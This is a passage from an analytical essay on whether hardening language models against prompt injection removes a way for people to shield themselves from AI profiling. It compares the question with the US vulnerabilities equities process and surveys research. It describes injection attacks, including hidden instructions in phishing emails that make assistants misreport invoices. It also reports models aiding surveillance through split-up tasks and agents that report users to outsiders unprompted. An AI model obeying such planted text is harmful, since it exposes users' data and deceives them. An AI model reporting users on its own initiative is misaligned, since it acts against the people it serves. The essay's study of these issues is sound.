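The people at risk from EchoLeak included many who had never used Copilot. An employee's mailbox may contain customers' complaints, applicants' CVs and colleagues' medical notes. All of these people are data subjects, and many are weaker parties. If Alice had written to the company about her new boiler, her address might have leaked too. Hardening therefore also protects data subjects, so it is wrong to see it as a transfer from them to operators.

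More such flaws became public in 2026. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) reports that outsiders could extract sensitive company data from two business AI platforms by typing into public forms. Both companies issued patches. The Hacker News reports another flaw, in Copilot's consumer version, which researchers disclosed to Microsoft in December 2025. Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, again with no sign of exploitation. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), a researcher at the security company Adversa showed that a web page could make xAI's assistant Grok leak users' chats and personal data. Grok was still leaking data in August, although xAI had known about the flaw since June.

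Researchers found the flaws in these cases, possibly before any criminal did, but criminals are also trying to use prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. Each email had a dangerous attachment for the human reader and a hidden instruction that could make the reader's assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two further campaigns, one running a payment scam and the other impersonating a cryptocurrency service.

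Google searched archived copies of public web pages for instructions planted for AI systems. Some were pranks or advertising, some were meant to guide summaries or keep AI systems out, and others were meant to steal data or delete files. The number of malicious ones rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Most looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google found few signs of advanced methods. The evidence that people are attempting hostile injection is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how much they have stolen, but Google expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

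Google's search also suggests that a model can distinguish a request not to crawl a page from a command to delete files, even though a model hijacked by either one would simply obey. Google used its Gemini model to classify the apparent intent of each suspicious passage, and people then checked the results. However, Gemini had that human help, and it was examining the text rather than carrying out a task for someone whose interests conflicted with the writer's.

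### Limiting the damage without hardening

Someone who wants to save Alice's line could accept all this and propose limiting what a fooled model can do instead of hardening it. Those limits would not affect her line, because it needs no privileges. Reddy and Gujral recommend restricting an assistant's access, keeping outside messages apart from internal documents, and controlling what can leave the system.

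Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies would do better to change the system around a machine learning model than to pay for a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't easily subvert. Robust models cost more to train and tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

In their simplest calculation, an error caused by an attack counts the same as any other error. If a normal model has accuracy A and a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth using only if it loses no more than A × p in accuracy. If A is 95 per cent and p is 1 per cent, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate.

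But a successful attack on an email assistant may cost far more than an ordinary error. If it costs k times as much, the same assumptions give the largest acceptable loss as

```
z = A × p × k / (1 − p + p × k)
```

If an attack costs 1,000 times as much and occurs in only one input in 10,000, the acceptable loss is about 8.6 percentage points. Raff and colleagues agree that a large difference in cost can justify a robust model. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to be much more resistant with only a small loss in chat quality, so hardening a language model may reduce performance less than Raff and colleagues' general figures imply.

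This calculation counts only the company's costs. If the broker used it, Alice's objection would count as an attack and the blank in her file as an error. The calculation would leave out her interest in the blank, which is the omission Kulynych and colleagues criticise.

Limiting access also fails against attacks that deceive the person reading the assistant's output. Mascellino describes an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false item to the assistant's summary, asking an employee to change a supplier's payment details. This attack can work even if the assistant has no permission to move money, because the employee will do it. Barracuda recommends that a person approve such changes, but a person who trusts the summary may approve this one too. The assistant therefore has to refuse the hidden instruction or warn the employee about it, and hardening is meant to make it do so.

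The two sides are hard to compare. Alice's line, if it works, keeps three guesses out of one broker's file, while a hostile line that works can expose years of correspondence, including other people's. For most people, the protection from hardening is probably worth much more. Someone hiding from a violent former partner might see it differently, because a correct guess at their home town could put them in danger. But Alice's line fails against most current models, so that person would need something much more reliable.

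### What developers might owe

A developer could argue that nobody owes anything to people who benefited from a defect. Suppose a landlord refuses to give one tenant a key, and the tenant gets in through a side door with a broken lock, which burglars also use. The landlord should repair the lock to protect everyone in the building, including this tenant. The tenant has no right to keep the lock broken, but repairing it makes it more urgent to provide the key they are entitled to.

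On this view, the landlord owed the tenant a key before anyone touched the lock. Similarly, a developer that sells the broker a cheap way to profile strangers bears some responsibility for the effects on them, whether or not a planted line ever worked. By hardening the model, the developer also removes one of the few ways those people could protect themselves. If that is right, the low success rates of protective lines mean that Alice loses less through hardening, but the developer still owes her almost as much.

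The broker would say that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove. A tenant has a right to enter the building, but Alice may have no right to stop strangers from drawing conclusions from what she posted in public. Much of the disagreement over the fourth premise is about whether she has such a right. People who think that anyone may infer anything from public writing will conclude that she is owed nothing, however well or badly injection works, while those who think that easy, large-scale profiling differs from a curious neighbour reading old posts will conclude that she is owed some protection.

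Security researchers have rarely treated this as an open question. For *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), Albert and three co-authors reviewed 91 papers on attacks and defences from the 2020 NeurIPS conference, which had asked all authors for a statement on their work's good and bad effects on society. They judged that 62 of the 88 statements they found treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for, and only 11 clearly did not. Thirty-eight statements assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good, 8 rejected the idea and 42 gave no clear answer.

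These figures have limits. The reviewers were critical of the assumptions they counted, though at least two of them read each paper and they discussed their disagreements. Two-thirds of the statements mainly repeated their paper's conclusions, so some authors may have given the matter little thought. The papers also predate the wide use of language models. The assumption that attackers are bad is more reasonable for an email assistant than for a police camera, since attacks on the assistant usually harm its user. Still, researchers who assume that every attack is hostile have no reason to test whether a defence harms someone like Alice.

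### Three different conclusions

People who accept the four premises can still disagree about what to do. The premises might seem to support leaving models unhardened, hardening them only for some operators, or hardening them for everyone and compensating those who lose protection. These have very different consequences for Alice:

| Conclusion | Her line on the forum | Her own email assistant | Main difficulty |
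|---|---|---|---|
| Do not harden | Works sometimes | Remains easy to hijack | The broker can use another developer's model |
| Harden only for some operators | Works sometimes, if the broker's model is unhardened | Protected better | Someone must identify abusive operators |
| Harden and compensate | Rarely works | Protected better | Someone must provide and enforce the replacement |

Leaving models unhardened is the option with the weakest support. If one developer did it, its customers would be exposed to theft and the broker would move to a competitor. If every developer did it, Alice would gain some unreliable protection on the forum but lose the more reliable protection that hardening gives her email.

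A developer could partly harden models by training them to refuse outsiders' requests to do something, while still following requests to leave something out. This would distinguish Alice from the stranger who wants her email forwarded. But the advertiser who wants a review model to overlook a scam is also asking it to leave something out. Partial hardening might be safe for a model that only summarises gardening posts, but not for one whose judgement protects other people.

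Albert and colleagues favour placing conditions on sales and hardening. They recommend that companies selling machine learning systems investigate how customers will use them, refuse customers with poor human rights records, and not help clients harden systems where rights are at risk. Their example is an authoritarian government trying to defeat protesters' masks. They also suggest building in features that log attacks and misuse, or disable a tool when someone abuses it. They model these proposals on the commercial spyware industry, where they admit that voluntary measures have had limited success in stopping abuse by governments.

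Their advice fits work that a supplier does for a particular client. If a police force asked a contractor for a filter to remove objections from protesters' posts before a model read them, the contractor could refuse. The advice fits general language models less well, because a developer trains one model for many customers and would have to keep a deliberately weaker version for the broker. A developer that knew enough about the broker to do this could refuse to serve it instead, which would protect Alice better. The weaker version could also harm Alice. If the model had access to the broker's files, a thief could plant an instruction in text the model reads and extract her profile along with everyone else's.

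A facial recognition camera that a mask can fool doesn't usually give strangers access to a protester's email, so leaving the camera unimproved does the protester little harm. With language models, however, the people who want to resist are often also users who need the protection that hardening provides. So Albert and colleagues' criticism of security research applies to language models better than their proposal to withhold hardening does.

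Hardening and compensating fits the premises best. It accepts that Alice loses something she was entitled to use and has little else, without requiring her and everyone else to put up with stolen email. It also separates the size of her loss, which may be small, from her need for a way to object, which is the same whether or not the exploit worked. But if a developer hardens its models now and provides a replacement two years later, the broker can profile the forum for those two years with even fewer obstacles than before.

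## What the vulnerability equities debate adds

Governments have had a similar argument about ordinary software. Spy agencies and police forces use flaws in programs to get into the computers of people they are investigating, and criminals can use the same flaws against anyone. An agency that finds a flaw can tell the software's maker, who will usually fix it, or keep it secret and use it. The United States makes this choice through the *vulnerabilities equities process*, where "equities" are different government bodies' interests in the decision.

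The comparison puts Alice in an unusual position because, like the spy agency in this debate, she wants a weakness to stay open so that she can use it.

### How the US government decides

The Obama administration set up the process, but the White House did not officially explain to the public how it works until it published the charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) reported that by then the government had lost control of classified hacking tools and others had used them in large attacks.

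Under the charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known must submit it for review. The review board has ten members: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, plus the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign systems and helps protect American ones, attends as part of the Defense Department and runs the board's secretariat.

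The members ask how many people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh those answers against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations, and consider whether the agency could get the same information another way. They also consider how American companies and relations with other countries would be affected if people learned that the government had kept the flaw secret.

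The default is to tell the maker about a flaw. The charter describes disclosure as clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, and the board may keep a flaw secret only if the government has a demonstrable and overriding interest in using it. The board must then review the case every year.

Some flaws never get this review. An agency may have obtained a flaw from a contractor or foreign partner under an agreement that limits disclosure, and sensitive operations can fall outside the normal procedure. The charter also excludes misuse of features that work as designed. A model that follows an instruction in a document is arguably doing what its developer trained it to do, so an agency that discovered prompt injection today might not have to submit it for review.

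Nobody on the board directly represents the people whose computers have the flaw, though Commerce and Homeland Security are supposed to consider them. New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) welcomed the new information about a process it called "highly secretive". In its first public count, reported by the journalist Kim Zetter in early 2025, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had withheld in earlier years. The count didn't include flaws the government was still withholding, so outsiders can't tell how often the board follows its default.

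### "Nobody but us"

The NSA's best-known loss is EternalBlue, an exploit (a working method of attack) for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years. The Shadow Brokers, a group that Dark Reading (2017) describes as leaking top-secret NSA tools, published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, apparently after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking files and demanding payment. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. The NotPetya attack used the same exploit in June.

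Agencies that keep a flaw secret hope that "nobody but us" can use it, a phrase associated with Michael Hayden, a former NSA director. Hayden argued that some flaws take so much skill or computing power to exploit that an adversary couldn't manage it. But the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue as a finished tool, so adversaries didn't have to discover anything. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, treat WannaCry and NotPetya as the downside of government hacking, since criminals can also use a flaw that an agency keeps for spying as long as it stays unpatched.

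### How often two people find the same flaw

Even if nobody steals a flaw, somebody else may find it. Two research teams tried to measure how often this happens. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's maker) from a private collection. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate reports of flaws in the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

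| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | About 200 that were secret when collected | More than 2,600 that people had reported |
| What counted | Someone else found the flaw and it became public | Two different parties reported the same flaw |
| Result | 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after one year, 40% after 14 years | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

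The two headline figures measure different things. RAND's 5.7 per cent is the share of flaws that become known within one year, and it rises over longer periods, while the 12.7 per cent is the share of reported flaws that a second party reported at any point. RAND's share also doesn't rise at a constant rate. At 5.7 per cent every year, about 56 per cent of the flaws would have become known after 14 years, but CyberScoop reports that only 40 per cent had.

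The two studies also looked at different kinds of flaw. Many bug hunters search the same browser with similar tools, often for a reward, so they tend to find the same flaws. As Herr and colleagues point out, an intelligence agency can combine several awkward flaws into one working attack, so it may hold many that nobody else would bother with. The public rediscovery rate would therefore be too high for an agency's collection. But public records could also understate the rate, because people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has fixed it. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Nobody knows how many more people would have found those flaws if they had stayed open for 6.9 years, the average life of a flaw in RAND's collection.

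Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* identifies a gap in RAND's measure, which counts flaws that became public. Critics of secrecy worry about foreign agencies that find the same flaw and also keep it secret. The collection RAND used was also small, and it came from someone who may have had an interest in showing that secrets last. Anyone whose own collection suggested otherwise had little reason to share it.

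In July 2017, Herr and colleagues suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws the US government was keeping secret. They corrected their work in October, removing that calculation and duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically. When Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented the study alongside RAND's, they described public research on zero-days as sparse.

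The teams drew different conclusions for policy. Herr told CyberScoop that a high rediscovery rate meant agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more aggressively. Ablon argued that disclosing a flaw can help an adversary that didn't know about it, because the adversary can then protect itself while keeping its own undisclosed flaws. But RAND found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted how long it would stay secret. A quarter of the flaws in its sample stayed secret for less than 18 months and another quarter for more than nine and a half years, so a board that wants to keep only the flaws likely to stay secret has little basis for choosing them.

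### Hacking instead of back doors

Another argument for using flaws doesn't depend on keeping them. American police wanted companies to build a way to wiretap into internet communication services. In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and colleagues argued that this would weaken the services for everyone, and that the police should instead get a warrant and use flaws that already exist.

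They also wanted the police to report each flaw to the maker as soon as they found or bought it. The police could still use the flaw for a while, because makers take time to write a fix and customers take time to install it. By the time the fix was installed, there would be other flaws to use.

Alice could take much the same position. She uses an existing weakness, doesn't ask anyone to preserve it, and accepts that her line will stop working when developers fix it. This avoids the objection that she is keeping other people's email open to thieves. But the police have specialists who can look for the next flaw, and they know when an attack has failed. Alice probably won't notice that her line has stopped working, because the broker's files look the same to her either way. The police also need a judge's permission for each target, whereas nobody checks who plants an instruction or why.

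### AI models that find flaws

Both rediscovery estimates cover a period when people did most of the searching. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which kinds they find. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and that attackers can run them as easily as maintainers can. If he is right, keeping a report confidential delays attackers much less than it used to.

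Even a rough idea of a flaw may be enough for AI agents to find an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who knew only roughly what a flaw was about when his agents found an exploit for it, before the public fix was available. Governments can't prevent this by controlling a few companies, since Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to find new flaws.

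An agency that relies on secrecy therefore has less reason to think that nobody else knows about a flaw. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how the agencies themselves may lose flaws faster as defenders find and fix them. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the expected flood of AI-found flaws demands changes to the US process, and the security company Rapid7 has also called for an update. The White House doesn't appear to have published a new charter, though.

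Instead, the government has created another body. An executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to form a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing flaws, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure cooperating voluntarily. The law firm Steptoe lists six members, all government officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA. The government calls the programme Gold Eagle. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts found the government's promises for it overblown, though it might help organisations decide what to fix first.

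Companies have also begun choosing who learns about vulnerabilities. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), Project Glasswing gave a few software vendors early access to a model that had already found thousands of zero-days, more than 99 per cent of them still unpatched. Other vendors had to wait, and critics have asked whether this selective access breaks American competition law.

### Two companies decide whom to tell

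On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings, aren't publishing their methods, and didn't name the affected algorithms.

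The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and support the government's call for everyone else to hurry too.

People outside this small group had much less information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that an NSA notice on 2 December called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting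 warnings that rattled markets. Bitcoin owners still couldn't tell whether the flaws affected the mathematics that protects their money.

The companies don't always go to the government first. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for flaws in ordinary software, which lets the software's maintainers decide who learns first. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack put any system in use at risk. The December findings concern mathematics that many products rely on and that no single maintainer can fix, which is a reasonable argument for secrecy, at least until the main users have switched.

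It's less clear that the US government should have been the only outsider to help decide what to reveal. The NSA has an interest in reading other people's encrypted messages as well as in protecting its own country's. In this case it urged people to abandon the affected cryptography, which suggests that it put defence first. But the companies' statement doesn't mention the equities process or describe any role for foreign users, who also depend on this cryptography. If Madhavapeddy's experience is typical, just announcing that a weakness exists may help other people find it. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, although they don't say whether these were the same ones.

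### The same questions about a model

The equities process can be compared with a developer's decision about prompt injection:

| Question | Software flaw | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Anyone who has found, bought or stolen it | Anyone who can write text that a model reads |
| Who would like it to stay open? | Spy agencies, police and criminals | People like Alice, and criminals |
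| Who decides? | The review board, if an agency holds the flaw | The developer |
| What does a fix do? | Closes the flaw on each computer that installs it | Makes injection succeed less often in new models |
| Whose interests go unrepresented? | Users of the software | People whose data the model processes |

If developers adopted the charter's default, they would harden their models unless someone showed an overriding interest in leaving the weakness open. Alice would probably lose under that rule, since hostile injection does much more harm than her line does good. But the agencies that use flaws sit on the board, so it must at least discuss what the government will lose by disclosing one. No one with a similar seat argues for Alice when a developer decides how to train a model.

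A developer could borrow this part of the process without leaving anyone's email exposed. Before releasing a hardened model, it could write down which legitimate uses of injection the training is likely to stop, who relies on them and what else those people could do. It could repeat this review each year, as the board does with the flaws it keeps secret. The review would cost very little compared with training a model. Even if it never changed a decision to harden, the developer would learn where people needed a replacement.

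### Where the comparison fails

Protective injection can't rely on a flaw that nobody else can use. The NSA could use EternalBlue against a few targets for years without revealing it to others, but Alice has to put her line where every broker's model will read it, and thieves can read it there too. Even if she found an unusual wording that worked very well, she would reveal it each time she used it, and it would protect nobody if she kept it secret. ICML's random phrases came closest to an exclusive injection, but the conference, unlike Alice, had a list to check the reviews against and the power to punish reviewers.

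The developer also knows about the weakness already, so no one has anything to disclose. It only has to decide how much effort to spend on reducing the weakness. An agency that benefits from keeping a flaw secret takes part in the decision to do so. Alice has no part in the developer's decision, even though she benefits if it does nothing. A developer that sells to brokers may even profit from hardening its model against her. It also has a good reason to harden the model for its other customers' safety, so it's hard for outsiders to tell how much her interests counted.

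Finally, training is a less complete fix than a patch. EternalBlue no longer works on a computer that has installed Microsoft's patch, but training only makes a model follow injected instructions less often, and Guo and colleagues found that attackers who adapt can make some of their attacks work again. Replacing a closed model for every customer at once does avoid the delay that left hospitals open to WannaCry, but old copies of an open-weight model can stay in use without the new training, much like unpatched Windows computers.

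The equities board decides whether to keep or disclose a flaw, whereas a developer chooses how often injection will succeed. Moderate hardening may therefore seem like a fair compromise between Alice and the thieves' victims.

### A calculation with invented figures

A simple formula shows when a compromise would help. Every figure below is invented. The value of leaving the weakness in place is

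```
V = s × [P × p × (1 − d) × (1 − r) − H × h]
```

where

- *s* is the share of injections that succeed
- *P* is the number of protective uses, and *p* is the value of each success
- *H* is the number of hostile uses, and *h* is the harm from each success
- *d* is the share of misusers, such as the broker, who can switch to a model that ignores injections
- *r* is the share of people who have another defence.

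If *V* is negative, the weakness does more harm than good.

Suppose people try 1,000 protective injections, each worth 10 units if it works, for a total of 10,000. Half of the misusers can switch models, which leaves 5,000, and a fifth of the people have another defence, which leaves 4,000. Thieves try 200 hostile injections, each of which does 50 units of harm if it works, for a total of 10,000. *V* is therefore (4,000 − 10,000)*s*, or −6,000*s*.

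If a successful theft does only 10 units of harm, the hostile total falls to 2,000 and *V* becomes +2,000*s*. *V* is zero when a theft does 20 units of harm, twice the value of a successful protective use.

| Success rate (*s*) | *V* if each theft does 50 units of harm | *V* if each theft does 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3,000 | +1,000 |
| 10% | −600 | +200 |
| 1% | −60 | +20 |

Changing the success rate changes the size of the total but never its sign. In the middle column, each step of hardening helps, so the developer should continue until injection never works or more training costs too much. In the right-hand column, each step does harm, so the developer should never have started. A compromise at 10 per cent isn't the best choice in either case, because it leaves part of the loss in place in the first and gives up part of the gain in the second.

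*V* depends heavily on whether the broker can switch. If every misuser could switch, the protective uses would be worth nothing and any theft would make *V* negative. Even if no misuser could switch and nobody had another defence, the protective uses would be worth 10,000, which equals the harm when each theft does 50 units.

### Different success rates for different uses

This changes if protective and hostile injections succeed at different rates. With 50 units of harm for each theft, the formula becomes

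```
V = 4,000 × (protective success rate) − 10,000 × (hostile success rate)
```

Leaving the remaining weakness in place is now worthwhile if protective injections succeed more than 2.5 times as often as hostile ones. If a defence lets through 30 per cent of protective injections but only 5 per cent of hostile ones, *V* is 1,200 − 500, or +700. The important property is *selectivity*, meaning how far a measure stops harmful uses of a model while leaving legitimate ones alone. A developer could make injection much rarer overall without improving selectivity.

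Current defences may even favour the thieves, who can test many wordings against a model and keep the one that works, whereas most protective lines on the web seem to be copies of stock phrases. If hardening leaves hostile injections with a 5 per cent success rate and protective ones with 1 per cent, *V* is 40 − 500, or −460. Hardening that stops amateurs but not experts would remove nearly all of Alice's protection while leaving much of the danger.

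There is also reason to expect the opposite. If defences mostly recognise requests that resemble known attacks, as Ye and colleagues think, they may miss a polite request to leave something out. A developer could find out which effect is stronger by giving a model both kinds of instruction and comparing the results. The comparison would be fair only if the developer tried as hard to find good wordings for Alice as for the attackers.

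### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the number of attacks stays the same whatever the success rate. More thieves would probably try if injection worked half the time than if it worked 1 per cent of the time. *H* would then rise with *s*, and the sign of *V* could change after all. The weakness might do a little good at a low success rate, when attacks are few, but great harm at a high one. Protective uses could also increase with the success rate if more people copied a line that they had seen work.

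Because the formula uses averages, it also treats 200 thefts that do 50 units of harm each the same as 199 that do none and one that does 10,000, such as a leak of a hospital's records. It leaves out the drawbacks of hardening, including models that refuse harmless requests, and the harm protective injection does to people who weren't misusing anything. It also gives no value to protest.

Fairness between groups is harder to add. Someone might argue that protecting a weaker party should count for more than the same benefit to anyone else. If each protective use counted three times, the 4,000 in the first calculation would become 12,000, and *V* would rise from −6,000*s* to +2,000*s*. But many victims of theft are also weaker parties, like the job applicants and customers whose details sit in a stranger's mailbox. If half of the 10,000 units of harm falls on weaker parties, that half should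 also count three times, which raises the hostile total to 20,000 and lowers *V* to −8,000*s*. With these figures, no extra weight for weaker parties could make leaving the weakness worthwhile, because theft harms them more than protective injection helps them.

The formula can't represent rights either. If Alice has a right not to be profiled, a larger benefit to other people wouldn't cancel it.

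Someone also has to estimate these quantities. Developers can estimate *H* from the attacks they detect, and companies that suffer a breach can put a price on *h*, but no company's accounts contain a figure for *p*, the value to Alice of having her income left blank. RAND and Herr and colleagues produced very different rates of rediscovery because they had data on different flaws. Similarly, a developer that only has data from its customers will know much more about the thieves' victims than about the people in the broker's files.

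## What could protect data subjects without an exploit

A replacement for Alice's line has to keep the broker from profiling her, and how well it does that depends partly on where the broker gets its model. The supplier of a closed model can set rules, notice abuse and close the broker's account. A broker with its own open-weight model has no such supplier and can alter the model as it likes. An exploit was most attractive against such a broker because it needed nobody's cooperation.

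### A model that refuses the job

Alice wouldn't need to write anything if the developer trained the model to weigh the interests of the people in its data and refuse abusive profiling, whoever asked for it. Hardening wouldn't prevent this, since the refusal doesn't depend on obeying Alice. It might even help, because the broker would have more trouble talking a hardened model out of the developer's rules. OpenAI's privacy rule and Anthropic's constitution both support this approach, but models have fallen well short of it in tests so far.

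Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, without logging in. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 surveillance requests in plain language. Among those requests and another 55 that used jailbreaks, 17 were about targeting individuals, and ChatGPT helped with 12. When asked to profile someone from a name and a city, it described how to combine public records, social media and data brokers' listings to work out where the person probably lives and what their daily routine is. Hussain chose the prompts to show the range of possible answers, so these rates don't measure how often ChatGPT would help a typical broker. Many of the answers were also methods or code rather than finished profiles.

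In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to profile real people who had consented. The first 30 people had written computer science papers, and the models started with only each person's name and institution. Without web search, Qwen3 Coder refused 97 per cent of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70 per cent and GPT-4o 10 per cent. With web search, all three refused none. They therefore refused only when they had almost nothing accurate to reveal, and complied once they could do real harm. Gemini's "deep research" mode, however, refused every request, which suggests that a developer can block this kind of job if it chooses to.

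A broker can also get around refusals by splitting up the work. Chen and colleagues built an agent that gave the model one small task at a time, such as judging whether a search result was relevant or adding a fact to a file. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person for less than $3, and 93 per cent of them were correct. Adding standing instructions to refuse privacy-related tasks made almost no difference. The highest refusal rate at any stage was 7 per cent, for GPT-4o, and nearly all the others were zero. Each task looks like clerical work, so a model may not detect that it is helping to build a profile. These models are no longer current, but newer ones will have the same difficulty if they are given only one piece of the job.

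In a second trial, with 30 volunteers from varied occupations, the agent worked out one person's weekly commute and where their family lived. It also used the restaurants they posted about to estimate how much money they had to spend. Alice's remarks about buses and boilers offer the same kind of clue. A pseudonym may not protect her. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), having an agent try to identify the person behind an anonymised profile cost between $1 and $4.

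An operator's standing instructions can also overcome a model's reluctance. In *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave ten models access to a fictional user's files and asked only for a summary. Six of them sometimes reported the user to somebody else without being told to. After the researchers spent less than $12 tuning the standing instructions to encourage surveillance, almost every model reported users in more than 75 per cent of cases.

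Gemini 3.1 Pro reported most often, in more than 90 per cent of cases, without any such tuning. In several cases it inferred that the organisation was spying on its staff and emailed outside regulators about that instead. A model that acts on its own view of strangers' conduct will also report people who have done nothing seriously wrong, as Gemini did, though some people would welcome its emails to regulators. Protecting Alice requires much less, since the model only has to decline.

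The newest closed models may do better than these results suggest. Jeong and colleagues cite figures published with Claude Fable 5 that show high refusal rates for Anthropic's models on a mix of tasks that included surveillance. But refusals don't protect data subjects from the broker with an open-weight model, because people can train the refusals out of it and share the modified model.

### An open notice

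Alice could also object openly, without trying to command the model. This works only if the operator or developer has told the model how to handle objections, or if a person reads the objection and acts on it. Hardening preserves this option only if models still read outsiders' text for information after they stop obeying it. A developer could test for that by checking whether a hardened model mentions an objection it has declined to follow.

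The closest large experiment is KillBench, which Lee, Kim and Park (2025) introduced in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* and revised in 2026. It tests whether a message on a web page can stop an agent that somebody is misusing, for example to collect personal details. Lee and colleagues ran 550 harmful requests and also showed the messages to agents doing 250 legitimate tasks.

| Message on the page | Misused agents halted | Legitimate tasks completed |
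|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Message developed by a program through trial and error | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice in plain language | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-generated string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The middle column averages over several models and set-ups and leaves out agents that refused before they reached the message. The last column comes from GPT-5.2 alone.

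Every message interfered with legitimate agents. The legal notice, which is the closest to something Alice might write, stopped nearly all the harmless work, so its selectivity in the weighing formula was very poor. A forum that put such a notice on every page would shut out its own members' assistants, including those used by people who can't easily read the screen. Alice's request is narrower, because a model could leave out her income and still summarise what she wrote about frost. KillBench includes no message with such a narrow request.

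The legal notice works far less well against uncooperative operators. In the ordinary set-up with GPT-5.2, it halted 73 per cent of the misused agents that reached it. On an open-weight model with its refusals removed, it halted 0.16 per cent, while the handwritten command halted 36 per cent and the message developed by trial and error halted 39 per cent. Against an operator who uses such a model, the exploit therefore worked more than 200 times as often as the notice. This is the best evidence that a notice can't fully replace the protection that hardening removes.

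The experiment by Lee and colleagues doesn't show that the exploit protects people dependably, because they made sure that the agents would read the message, whereas a broker can delete it first. An operator can also instruct its agents in advance to disregard such messages. Adding this to Grok 4.3's standing instructions reduced the share of all runs that the strongest message halted from 71 to 31 per cent.

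### robots.txt and AI Preferences

A *preference signal* states, in an open, machine-readable form, how someone wants others to use their content. The oldest is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated crawlers should avoid. Hardening doesn't affect it, because a crawler's ordinary software can read the file before any model sees the page. But under the 2022 technical standard, its rules are "not a form of access authorization", and the crawler's owner decides whether to comply.

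Many bots don't comply with robots.txt. Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University found in 2025 that bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and that some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. Khodayari and colleagues note that agents built on language models don't consistently respect it. *Out of Sight* (2026) points out that robots.txt, like some blocking services and licensing protocols, relies on crawlers to identify themselves. An agent that works through a normal browser looks much like a human visitor.

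The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called AI Preferences in early 2025. The group is meant to agree on a vocabulary for stating how content may be used and on ways to attach these preferences to it, such as a line in robots.txt or a label sent with a page. Enforcing the preferences is outside its remit. Early drafts had categories for uses such as search and training AI models. The group missed its first target date of August 2025.

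Even a finished standard might not suit Alice. The forum's owner, rather than Alice, controls robots.txt. She may be happy for a search engine to index her advice and for a model to summarise it, as long as nobody uses it to estimate her income. She would need a category for profiling, and a way to label a single post so that the label stays with it when it is copied.

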